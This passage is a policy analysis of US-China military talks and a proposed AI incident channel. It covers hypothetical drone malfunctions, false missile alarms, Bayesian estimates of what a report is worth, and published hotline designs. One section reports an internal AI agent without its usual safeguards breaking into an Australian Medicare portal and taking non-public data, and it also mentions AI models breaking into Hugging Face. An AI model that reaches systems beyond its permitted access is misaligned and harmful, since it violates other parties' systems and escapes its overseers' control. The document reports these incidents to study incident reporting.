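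Higher-level contact recovered that autumn. On 31 October, a day after Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Dong in Malaysia. According to The Watch, Hegseth said they had agreed to set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate any problems that arise" and would meet again to settle the details. In December, Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for China, hosted Major General Ye Jiang for the 19th Defense Policy Coordination Talks. Smith supported a wider range of military communication, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025), which does not mention AI.

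In July 2026 Smith told guests at the Chinese embassy in Washington that the Pentagon was repairing "a once broken military-to-military channel". At the same event, the ambassador, Xie Feng, welcomed the improvement but listed Taiwan among four "red lines" that Washington should not challenge (Robson 2026, in Stars and Stripes). An analyst quoted in the article attributes the recovery to American toughness on trade. The date of the Malaysia meeting suggests a simpler explanation, that the defence chiefs could talk once the presidents had.

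### The working group's first three meetings

The Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group first met by teleconference on 28 and 29 October 2020. The US presidential election was days away, and The Star's *China-US tension* (2020) reported rumours that the Trump administration might attack Chinese-claimed islands in the South China Sea. The American side included civilian officials, the Joint Staff and Indo-Pacific Command. The two sides agreed on the importance of "timely communication during a crisis", according to a Pentagon statement in the South China Morning Post's *China-US tension*. General Mark Milley made the first of his two reassuring calls to his Chinese counterpart the next day, so the meeting had evidently not settled Chinese fears.

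The group did not hold its second meeting until October 2024. Austin and Dong had planned it in Singapore that May, according to the U.S. Department of War. The meeting was about how the two sides could talk more during periods of high tension, but within weeks the PLA was refusing American requests to talk.

Neither side's account of the fourth meeting gives a date for the third. It must have taken place between October 2024 and November 2026, most likely in 2025, since the Pentagon calls the meetings annual.

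American officials found the PLA more willing to discuss how to communicate than to discuss its forces. In December 2024 Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's assistant secretary for the Indo-Pacific, said that Washington had tried to discuss China's military modernisation and had met an "explicit refusal to talk about that", according to the transcript in CSIS's *A Discussion on the Defense Department’s 2024 China Military Power Report* (2024). He said the same was true of space and cyber operations. At the same event Michael Chase, who had led the American side in the September 2021 talks, said that lower-level talks on operational safety, terminology and crisis communication had gone ahead, as reported in Defense One's *US military needs to talk to China on space, cyber issues* (2024).

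In that answer, Ratner described PLA officers attending meetings but declining to discuss particular subjects, which is the same behaviour Gregory Allen described in his account of the two refusals. This makes Allen's account more believable, although Ratner did not confirm it because he did not name AI. Ratner's description also supports secrecy as an explanation, because the PLA declined to discuss the subjects that would have required it to describe its capabilities or plans.

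Michael Swaine's manual for the Quincy Institute, *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, says that by August 2026 the working group had discussed many of the crisis guidelines that Chinese and American experts had already accepted in unofficial talks, but had not reached a final agreement. Under one guideline, each side would respond promptly when the other makes contact and would not treat an early silence as hostile. Swaine based the manual on more than 15 years of simulations and dialogues with Chinese experts.

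Swaine sees a long-standing disagreement over the purpose of military talks as one obstacle. Chinese officers have resisted improving crisis procedures unless the two sides also discuss "prevention", meaning the American policies they believe cause crises. The Americans accept that prevention matters but do not want the talks to stall over basic policy.

### The memorandum and the November meetings

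The two militaries were discussing better channels before Xi's September visit to Washington, according to sources cited in The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026). After the visit, Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) reported that they would sign the memorandum "as soon as possible". The Chinese list of summit results, in a Xinhua report carried by China Military, mentions the memorandum in the same sentence as the search for the remains of missing American servicemen, on which the two militaries already cooperated well. Neither the first Xinhua report nor the list gives a deadline. The two sides agreed on the Defence Telephone Link in February 2008 after years of American efforts to negotiate it, according to War on the Rocks.

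The working group's fourth meeting, on 2 and 3 November, was an obvious opportunity to make progress. Cynthia Carras led for the Pentagon and Senior Colonel Wang Wei for the PLA. The American account in Newsroom America is mostly about practical ways to communicate, and includes a promise of further talks in the coming months. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese and U.S. Defense Establishments Maintain Coordination on Dialogues at Different Levels* (2026), puts the presidents' consensus first and describes communication as part of a stable relationship. Neither account mentions AI, autonomous systems or uncrewed vehicles, or the memorandum that the two militaries had agreed to less than six weeks earlier.

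Carras and Wang almost certainly discussed the memorandum, though neither government reported it, so they could also have discussed AI. The accounts do show that neither side wanted to present AI as part of the group's work.

The MMCA delegations met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, after a working group meeting in Hawaii in May. The Chinese account of the November session, China Military's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026), does not mention AI or uncrewed craft. The Standard's account of the May meeting, *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety*, says good communication helps "frontline troops" behave more professionally, which assumes that the craft have crews.

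In mid-November the South China Morning Post reported that disagreement inside the US administration was slowing negotiations on the memorandum. The Russian magazine Profile summarised the report on 15 November and added that the two sides were trying to reach an agreement before the Shenzhen summit. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and neither government seems to have explained the delay in public. If the report is right, Washington was holding up a crisis agreement that Beijing said it wanted, whereas American officials usually complain that Beijing is the one holding back. The disagreement may have been about the dispute over prevention, since some American officials might fear that Beijing would use the word to object to patrols or arms sales, but this is a guess.

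The presidents met on 19 November without announcing a signature. At a three-way summit with Russia that day, Xi called for "establishing crisis communication and prevention mechanisms", according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). He would probably have mentioned the memorandum if the two militaries had just signed it. The next day, the newspaper reviewed recent military contacts without mentioning a signature, and no later report of one seems to exist. On 13 November, a reporter had asked the Chinese defence ministry about possible visits to China by Hegseth and the American commander in the Pacific. The spokesman, Chen Xi, neither confirmed nor denied them, but either visit would be a natural occasion for signing.

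### Which channel would carry the message?

Economic officials have led US work on an AI incident channel, while the military forums have no published AI agenda. It was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent who disclosed even the presidents' understanding about human involvement in military decisions, according to a Reuters report in Military Times. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

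Suppose an American uncrewed patrol boat loses track of its position one night in the South China Sea and hits a Chinese frigate, injuring several sailors. Its operators ashore see the fault on their screens, and they would have several ways to try to tell the PLA that nobody ordered the collision.

| Route | Who would receive the message | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's radio | The frigate's captain | May need a crewed American ship nearby; the captain cannot speak for Beijing |
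| Call between theatre commanders | The PLA's Southern Theatre Command | The 2024 call took almost ten months to arrange |
| Defence Telephone Link | The PLA's Office of International Military Cooperation | The two sides normally arrange calls in advance |
| AI incident channel | Not announced | No sign that it operates |
| MMCA | Chinese naval officers | Meets only twice a year |

After the radio, the best channel for the American explanation is probably the Office of International Military Cooperation, which is also the Pentagon's partner in the working group. The Quincy Institute manual suggests that a report from the frigate would go to the theatre command, then to this office, and then to the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which advises Xi. The American explanation and the frigate's report could therefore reach the same office before China's civilian leaders decided what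 had happened. Those leaders might also have live video from the scene, according to insiders cited in the manual, but it would not show why the boat hit the frigate.

The Americans should not expect a quick answer. In simulations, Chinese players began by asking who was to blame, whether the event was plausibly an accident, and how close it was to Chinese territory. Swaine writes that Chinese leaders will not respond until they have settled such questions, and that Americans tend to read the silence as hostility. An early message about the fault would still be worth sending, because it could influence the discussion in Beijing even if nobody replied for a day.

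The AI incident channel would be a poor first choice even if it were working. In the first half hour, the operators might not know whether the navigation software had failed, an antenna had broken or someone had jammed the signal. If they had to decide whether this was an AI incident before choosing whom to contact, they would lose time on a question that did not matter to the frigate's crew, since a collision with a warship is a military incident whatever caused it.

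### Whether to bring AI into the military forums

That is one argument for discussing AI in existing forums. The officers who attend the MMCA meetings come from the forces that would encounter each other's uncrewed craft. In November 2025, the American delegates represented the Pacific Fleet, the Pacific Air Forces and the Coast Guard, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2025). The two sides already review the rules for encounters at these meetings every year, so they could ask how a crewed ship should treat a boat that does not answer the radio. A separate group on terms and translations, which first met in June 2024, could settle what each side means by "autonomous". Neither discussion would require the PLA to explain how its software works, so both seem closer to the subjects it has accepted than to those it refused to discuss with Ratner's colleagues.

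The objection to these forums is that another dispute over Taiwan could stop them just when an AI incident would be most likely to start a war. China stopped the MMCA meetings after Nancy Pelosi visited the island in 2022 (Defense News, 2024). A government planning for the next Taiwan crisis would want at least one non-military channel to Beijing.

Keeping AI talks separate from military talks protects them only partly. In 2022 Beijing also suspended civilian contacts such as climate talks, but not trade talks. In November 2024 it refused a meeting of defence ministers but let the MMCA meetings go ahead. Beijing seems to decide case by case which contacts to cut off, so a channel's chances of staying open depend at least as much on whether China finds it useful as on whether civilians run it. A channel that stayed open but could not reach the PLA would also do little to help the two ships.

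Swaine thinks the two governments already rely too heavily on purely military procedures. He proposes two levels of talks, one on policy and one on handling crises, with some officials attending both, though he concedes that this would take considerable time. He also recommends a round-the-clock link between operational commands, staffed by officers. This would suit the patrol boat's operators much better than a semi-annual meeting.

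The memorandum could help sooner if it required each side to explain any dangerous accident involving its forces, whatever the cause. That would cover software failures without mentioning AI, so PLA officers would not have to accept a subject they had refused before, and negotiators would not have another definition to argue over. The two sides could discuss uncrewed craft separately at the MMCA meetings in 2027. Different accounts of the same collision would make an honest explanation look like a lie, so if the AI incident channel also opened, the Americans could send the same message through both routes, provided the Pentagon wrote it.

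## How an AI incident channel would work, and where it would fail

Communicating about an AI incident involves six stages. The state whose system failed must detect the failure, decide to disclose it and send a message. The other state must receive the message, check it as far as it can and respond. The channel the two governments agreed to establish in September 2026 would mainly help with sending and receiving, which are probably the easiest stages.

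### A drone that fires without orders

Suppose a Chinese armed drone patrolling the South China Sea fires a missile at an American destroyer and wounds two sailors, although nobody ordered it to fire. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl 2024) describes a similar hypothetical case with the roles reversed, in which an American autonomous system malfunctions there and the Pentagon wants the PLA to know that the system's behaviour is unintended.

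If the drone is still transmitting, its operators will see within seconds that it has fired a missile without a command. But a drone that misbehaves may also have lost its data link. Its operators would then know only that they had lost contact, and the destroyer's crew would know about the missile before the drone's owner did.

Deciding to disclose the incident will probably take longer. The operators have to report an embarrassing failure to their superiors, and someone has to approve telling the Americans before anyone understands the cause. Waiting to learn the cause would be a mistake, because the Americans most urgently need to know whether anyone ordered the shot. A first message could be limited to the time and place, the type of craft, a statement that nobody ordered it to fire, and what the PLA is doing to prevent another shot. If the two governments had agreed on a form for this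 message in advance, a duty officer could fill it in within minutes.

The officer would also need a link that works at short notice. The Defence Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, according to Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group.

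On the American side, someone has to translate the message, understand it and get it to the right commander. The destroyer's captain will not wait for that before defending the ship. The message matters more to whoever is deciding whether to strike the airfield the drone came from, and that decision may take hours.

*AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, notes that outsiders can observe how an autonomous craft behaves even if they cannot see its code. The Americans could therefore watch what the PLA does next. If every Chinese drone of the same type turned for home within minutes of the message, American radar would show it. A force preparing a second attack would be unlikely to recall its drones.

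The United States should first acknowledge the message, even if nobody in Washington believes the explanation yet. Otherwise the PLA would not know whether its message had arrived, and might start preparing for retaliation.

### What a message is worth

Some invented numbers illustrate how much such a message should change the American commander's mind. Suppose the commander at first puts a 40% chance on a deliberate attack. If the shot was a malfunction, China would report it 90% of the time. If it was an attack, China would still claim a malfunction 60% of the time, to delay retaliation. The standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence is:

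posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the chance of an attack divided by the chance of a malfunction, or 40/60. The likelihood ratio is how often an attacker would send the message divided by how often an innocent sender would, or 60/90. Multiplying them gives odds of an attack of 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%.

| What the commander receives | How often, if an attack | How often, if a malfunction | Likelihood ratio | Revised chance of an attack |
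|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plain report of a malfunction | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 31% |
| A report with evidence that is hard to fake | 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 7% |
| No report | 40% | 10% | 4 | 73% |

The plain report helps only a little. Recalling every similar drone could be strong enough evidence to bring the figure down to 7%, because an attacker would rarely be willing to stop using them.

Silence has a larger effect than the plain report. A commander who would retaliate only if an attack seemed more likely than not would hold fire at 40% or 31%, but would strike at the 73% that follows silence. If a channel makes reports reassuring, their absence becomes alarming, which is dangerous when the sender has not noticed its own failure.

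The 73% depends on an innocent sender nearly always knowing what happened. Suppose the PLA notices only half of its drones' malfunctions and reports 90% of those. An innocent PLA would then send a report only 45% of the time, and silence would lower the commander's estimate of the chance of an attack to about 33%. A plain report would raise it to about 47%, because an attacker always knows what it has done and can have an excuse ready. So the commander can't interpret either a report or silence without knowing roughly how well the PLA monitors its own systems, and Gregory Allen wrote that the Americans know very little about such things.

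The commander does not have to wait, however, because an American question about the drone would prompt the PLA to look for a failure it had missed. The PLA's silence would be meaningful only after it had had time to look.

### A false missile warning

Suppose Chinese warning software wrongly reports incoming American missiles. The Chinese officers think their system is working, and no American system has failed, so neither side knows of a malfunction to report.

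China could ask whether the United States had launched anything. The United States would say no whether or not it had, so its answer would be almost no evidence either way. Chinese commanders would also have reasons not to ask, since the question would reveal that they were on alert and, if the attack were real, that they had detected it. They would have half an hour at most, and translation in both directions would use up some of it.

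The Americans might notice unusual movements of Chinese missile launchers and offer reassurance without being asked. General Mark Milley gave his Chinese counterpart similar reassurance in 2020, reportedly over the Defence Telephone Link, according to Ruhl. But the Chinese fears that prompted it lasted long enough for intelligence agencies to notice them, whereas a false alarm may be over in ten minutes.

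Better evidence would have to come from sensors. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to exchange missile-warning data at a joint centre in Moscow, which would have let each side compare an alarm with the other's readings, but they never opened it. A message-based channel is least useful during a false alarm, when the danger is greatest. Independent sensors, and officers with time to question their readings, would help more then. The channel is more useful the next day, when China could explain why its forces had gone on alert.

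### AI agents that enter foreign networks

News of an AI incident can travel slowly even between friendly countries, as one case shows. Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent at the American company OpenAI was working on a request to research medical spending. The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, it first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

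OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a security flaw. The prime minister's office and Australia's senior cyber security officials heard about the breach nine days after the email.

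Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September. He said investigators did not believe the agent had reached personal information (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, transcript, 2026). He also complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026).

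The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. Detection took up to 54 of those days, deciding to send the message and sending it took 29, and the message then took nine days to pass through the Australian government. A staffed incident channel could have saved most of those nine days. A legal duty to report might have shortened the 29 days, but only closer monitoring by OpenAI would have sped up detection.

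The consequences could be far worse if a similar agent entered a PLA logistics network during a dispute over Taiwan. The PLA might find the intruder before the company did. The US government, if asked for an explanation, would truthfully say it knew nothing, but it would say the same about a secret operation. If the PLA expected an innocent government to know about such incidents and report them promptly, it would wrongly take the lack of a report as a sign of an attack, as in the third row of the table.

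A full investigation would come too late to correct that mistake. After OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI worked with a security adviser and two outside investigators and published its 38-page report on 26 August, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026).

The company could supply other evidence within hours. It could shut the agents down and, through the two governments, give the victim a list of every machine the agents had entered and when. The PLA could compare the list with its own records. An attacker would be reluctant to send a complete list because it would lose its access to those machines, so the list could serve as the same kind of evidence as the recall of the drones.

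### Published designs

Horowitz and Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled partly on the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies. States would agree on how autonomous craft should behave near each other, especially at sea and in the air, and might also give notice of deployments in disputed areas. Their militaries would consult about problems, possibly over a hotline.

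They think the best rules are ones that a state would harm itself by breaking. For example, each state could declare that its autonomous ships fire only if fired upon, which gives everyone else a reason not to shoot first. They also suggest marking craft with lights, paint or radio signals to show how autonomous each one is, but warn that a signal others trust but misunderstand could be more dangerous than no signal. They admit that rules fail when states gain by breaking them. Submarines in the First World War could not obey the old rules for stopping merchant ships without surfacing and exposing themselves, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed.

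Few people had worked on the details. Founders Pledge, where Ruhl works, gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether the agreement was feasible. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports that one participant in a project workshop thought people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems that day than in all the time before it. CNAS (2024) then proposed measures for uncrewed systems to prevent incidents that might inflame US-China tensions. More recently, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggested that an autonomous incidents agreement could build on existing US-China talks about maritime incidents.

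Ruhl would instead adapt the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. The two governments would discuss AI incidents over a new or existing hotline, and might also notify each other of major AI training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. Getting notice of training runs would be much harder than getting notice of accidents, because companies would have to reveal their plans to a rival government.

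Elmgren and Koh's proposal is narrower and mainly civilian. The two sides would voluntarily exchange technical facts about incidents and leave questions of blame to other forums. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes regular meetings modelled on the MMCA. Officials would agree on definitions and notification procedures, share information about risks and review past incidents.

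CATALINK, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, is a design for a hotline between the leaders of nuclear-armed states. In *The CATALINK Brief* (2026), the institute describes a simple device, the Puck, that sends text messages in minutes. Software called the Broker chooses a route for each message, and one route is an always-on network that uses several radio frequencies. The design has no special provisions for AI.

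| Design | Who would use it | Where it would help most | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Autonomous Incidents Agreement | Armed forces | A drone that fires without orders | Does little about agents in networks |
| Ruhl's incidents agreement | Political leaders and militaries | A drone that fires without orders | Leaves thresholds and staffing open |
| Elmgren and Koh's channel | Civilian agencies | Agents in civilian networks | No direct route to the PLA |
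| Godek and Elmgren's dialogue | Officials, companies and military specialists | Preparing for incidents and reviewing them | Meetings are too slow for a crisis |
| CATALINK | Leaders of nuclear-armed states | A crisis that has damaged other links | Cannot make a denial believable |

These designs are largely compatible. The two governments could write rules for drones, staff an office to handle messages and keep a simple device in reserve, although each part they add gives them more to negotiate.

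### Thresholds and staff

Elmgren and Koh would count an event as an AI incident if it endangers life or property and needs an "urgent large-scale response". This definition would probably exclude the Medicare breach, and perhaps a drone that wounded two sailors. They would leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels, which is sensible once everyone knows who was responsible, but the victim often doesn't know that in the first hours.

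*When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* argues for early escalation, because other countries can help contain an incident only if they hear of it in time. It proposes eight criteria for analysts to apply in sequence, and tests them on real incidents. A duty officer who has to decide quickly needs a shorter test, and could ask whether the system used a weapon, crossed a border or entered another state's network without an order. The operators can usually answer these questions before they know the cause. This test would leave less to judgement than the one in the 1971 agreement.

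A short list of events would also avoid an argument about what AI security means. Lonergan notes that China sees the risks of AI partly as risks to the security of the regime and the Party. Beijing might therefore want to use the channel to complain about political material from American chatbots, which Washington would be unlikely to accept as an incident.

The low threshold would produce some trivial messages, but these would give the staff practice. The form would only need a field to mark each message as urgent or routine.

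Staff would need technical knowledge and authority as well as practice. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that if no agency can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise further action, the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process". Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead for the US, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main contact with advanced AI developers. They suggest the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI, as the Chinese counterparts.

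They compare this to the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which has a State Department official as director and a senior active-duty military officer as deputy. They would replace the deputy with an official from CAISI. That would help with a runaway software agent, but for an incident involving a drone, the military deputy is the most important feature to copy. They prefer civilian agencies because political disputes are more likely to disrupt military ones. This is a good reason to put civilians in charge, but not to exclude military officers. The Central Military Commission would have to send the Chinese officers.

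### The companies' duty to report

Private companies run many of the systems most likely to enter foreign networks. Lim and Kok (2026) point out in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the American proposal did not include private-sector involvement.

Some governments already require companies to report AI incidents, but the deadlines vary widely. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). California's SB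 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027.

China also requires incident reports. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) finds that Chinese authorities now treat AI incidents as a possible source of catastrophe, like epidemics and natural disasters, but that China's preparations for such an emergency remain underdeveloped.

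Laws like these would probably not have sped up the Medicare warning much. The company did not notice the breach for the first 54 days, so it could not have reported it during that time. California's law applies to "critical safety incidents", and a break-in at a statistics portal that hurt nobody would probably not have qualified. Reports under such laws also go to the company's regulators, who have no general duty to pass them to a foreign government.

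An incident channel would work better if companies had to tell their own government within a day of learning that one of their systems had entered a foreign government's network. The government would then send a short warning through the channel. Companies might investigate more slowly if an early report exposed them to fines or lawsuits, so the law could protect them from punishment if a prompt first report later proved wrong.

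Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that domestic reporting is weak in both countries but do not want to wait for it to improve before setting up the channel. That is reasonable, since setting up the channel will take time. Until reporting improves, though, each government will mostly be able to warn the other only about failures its own agencies have noticed.

### Backup links and drills

AI agents could also attack the channel. A government that had found intruders in its networks might not receive a message sent over them, or might not trust it. CATALINK's designers try to address this by keeping the system simple. The code is public and short enough for users to understand every line, and each state would build and maintain its own equipment with suppliers it trusts.

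Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) presents CATALINK as an addition to existing hotlines. Its developers want most nuclear-armed states to support it, which could take many years. In the meantime, the United States and China could send each urgent message over two unrelated links, such as a military line and an embassy, with a code agreed in advance to show it is genuine.

Regular test messages would show whether the links worked, but they would not test detection or the decision to disclose. A better drill would give a drone operator a simulated failure without warning and time how long an accurate message took to reach a commander on the other side. In some drills the operator should see nothing wrong, so that the other side has to ask. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) considers joint exercises with AI scenarios when it assesses countries' readiness for cross-border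 incidents. The United States and China do not appear to have held an official one together.

Drill messages would have to be impossible to mistake for real ones, unlike the American training tape of 1979.

### Objections to a channel

An incident channel would be too slow to stop fighting at machine speed. American and Chinese writers have both imagined battles that move too fast for people to control, which some Americans call "hyperwar". If two groups of drones can destroy each other in seconds, a message that takes minutes will arrive too late. Rules already built into the drones, such as firing only if fired upon, would have to restrain them. The channel is for the decisions that come next, such as whether to bomb an airfield, which political leaders can take hours over if they choose. It would lose much of its value if either side handed those decisions to machines too. It would also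 be too slow to settle most missile alarms.

An attacker could use the channel to pass off an attack as an accident, but it can already try that through an ambassador or a press conference. The channel therefore adds little to the risk of deception, as long as the receiver treats an unsupported claim as weak evidence. A government that lied would also find it harder to convince anyone after a real accident. Even honest governments can struggle to be believed. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Washington blamed outdated maps, and Beijing rejected the explanation.

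The objection about exposure is harder to answer. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that the transparency needed to reassure a rival may also reveal weaknesses that the rival could exploit. Kyle Chan's answer, in China Daily, is "selective sharing", which would begin with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. A first message that left out the cause would fit that approach. But the recall of the drones would still reveal that the PLA could not use them for a while. The recall persuades the Americans because it puts the PLA at this disadvantage, so the PLA can reduce its exposure only by giving up some of its credibility.

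China might not answer. Elmgren and Koh say that American calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the embassy bombing and again after the 2001 aircraft collision. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that both countries could easily set up a notification mechanism, but that the question was whether they would use it effectively. Ruhl sees China's record as a reason to work harder to build the habit of using hotlines. Written messages would help, because an official who is not allowed to reply can still read a warning and pass it on. China would also have a stronger reason to communicate if its own drone had fired, because its forces would face retaliation. None of this would help if Beijing ordered its staff to ignore the channel.

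Finally, a channel could make both governments overconfident. They might deploy systems with less testing because they expected to explain any accident, or a commander might relax too soon after a convincing message. Even a 7% chance of a deliberate attack, though low enough to hold fire, is too high to take a ship off alert. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that a notification mechanism requires only that the two sides recognise their shared vulnerabilities, not that they trust each other first. The governments would also need to know how well the channel worked. If drills showed that a warning usually took six hours to get from a drone's operator to the opposing commander, neither side should count on it to stop a retaliatory strike planned sooner than that.
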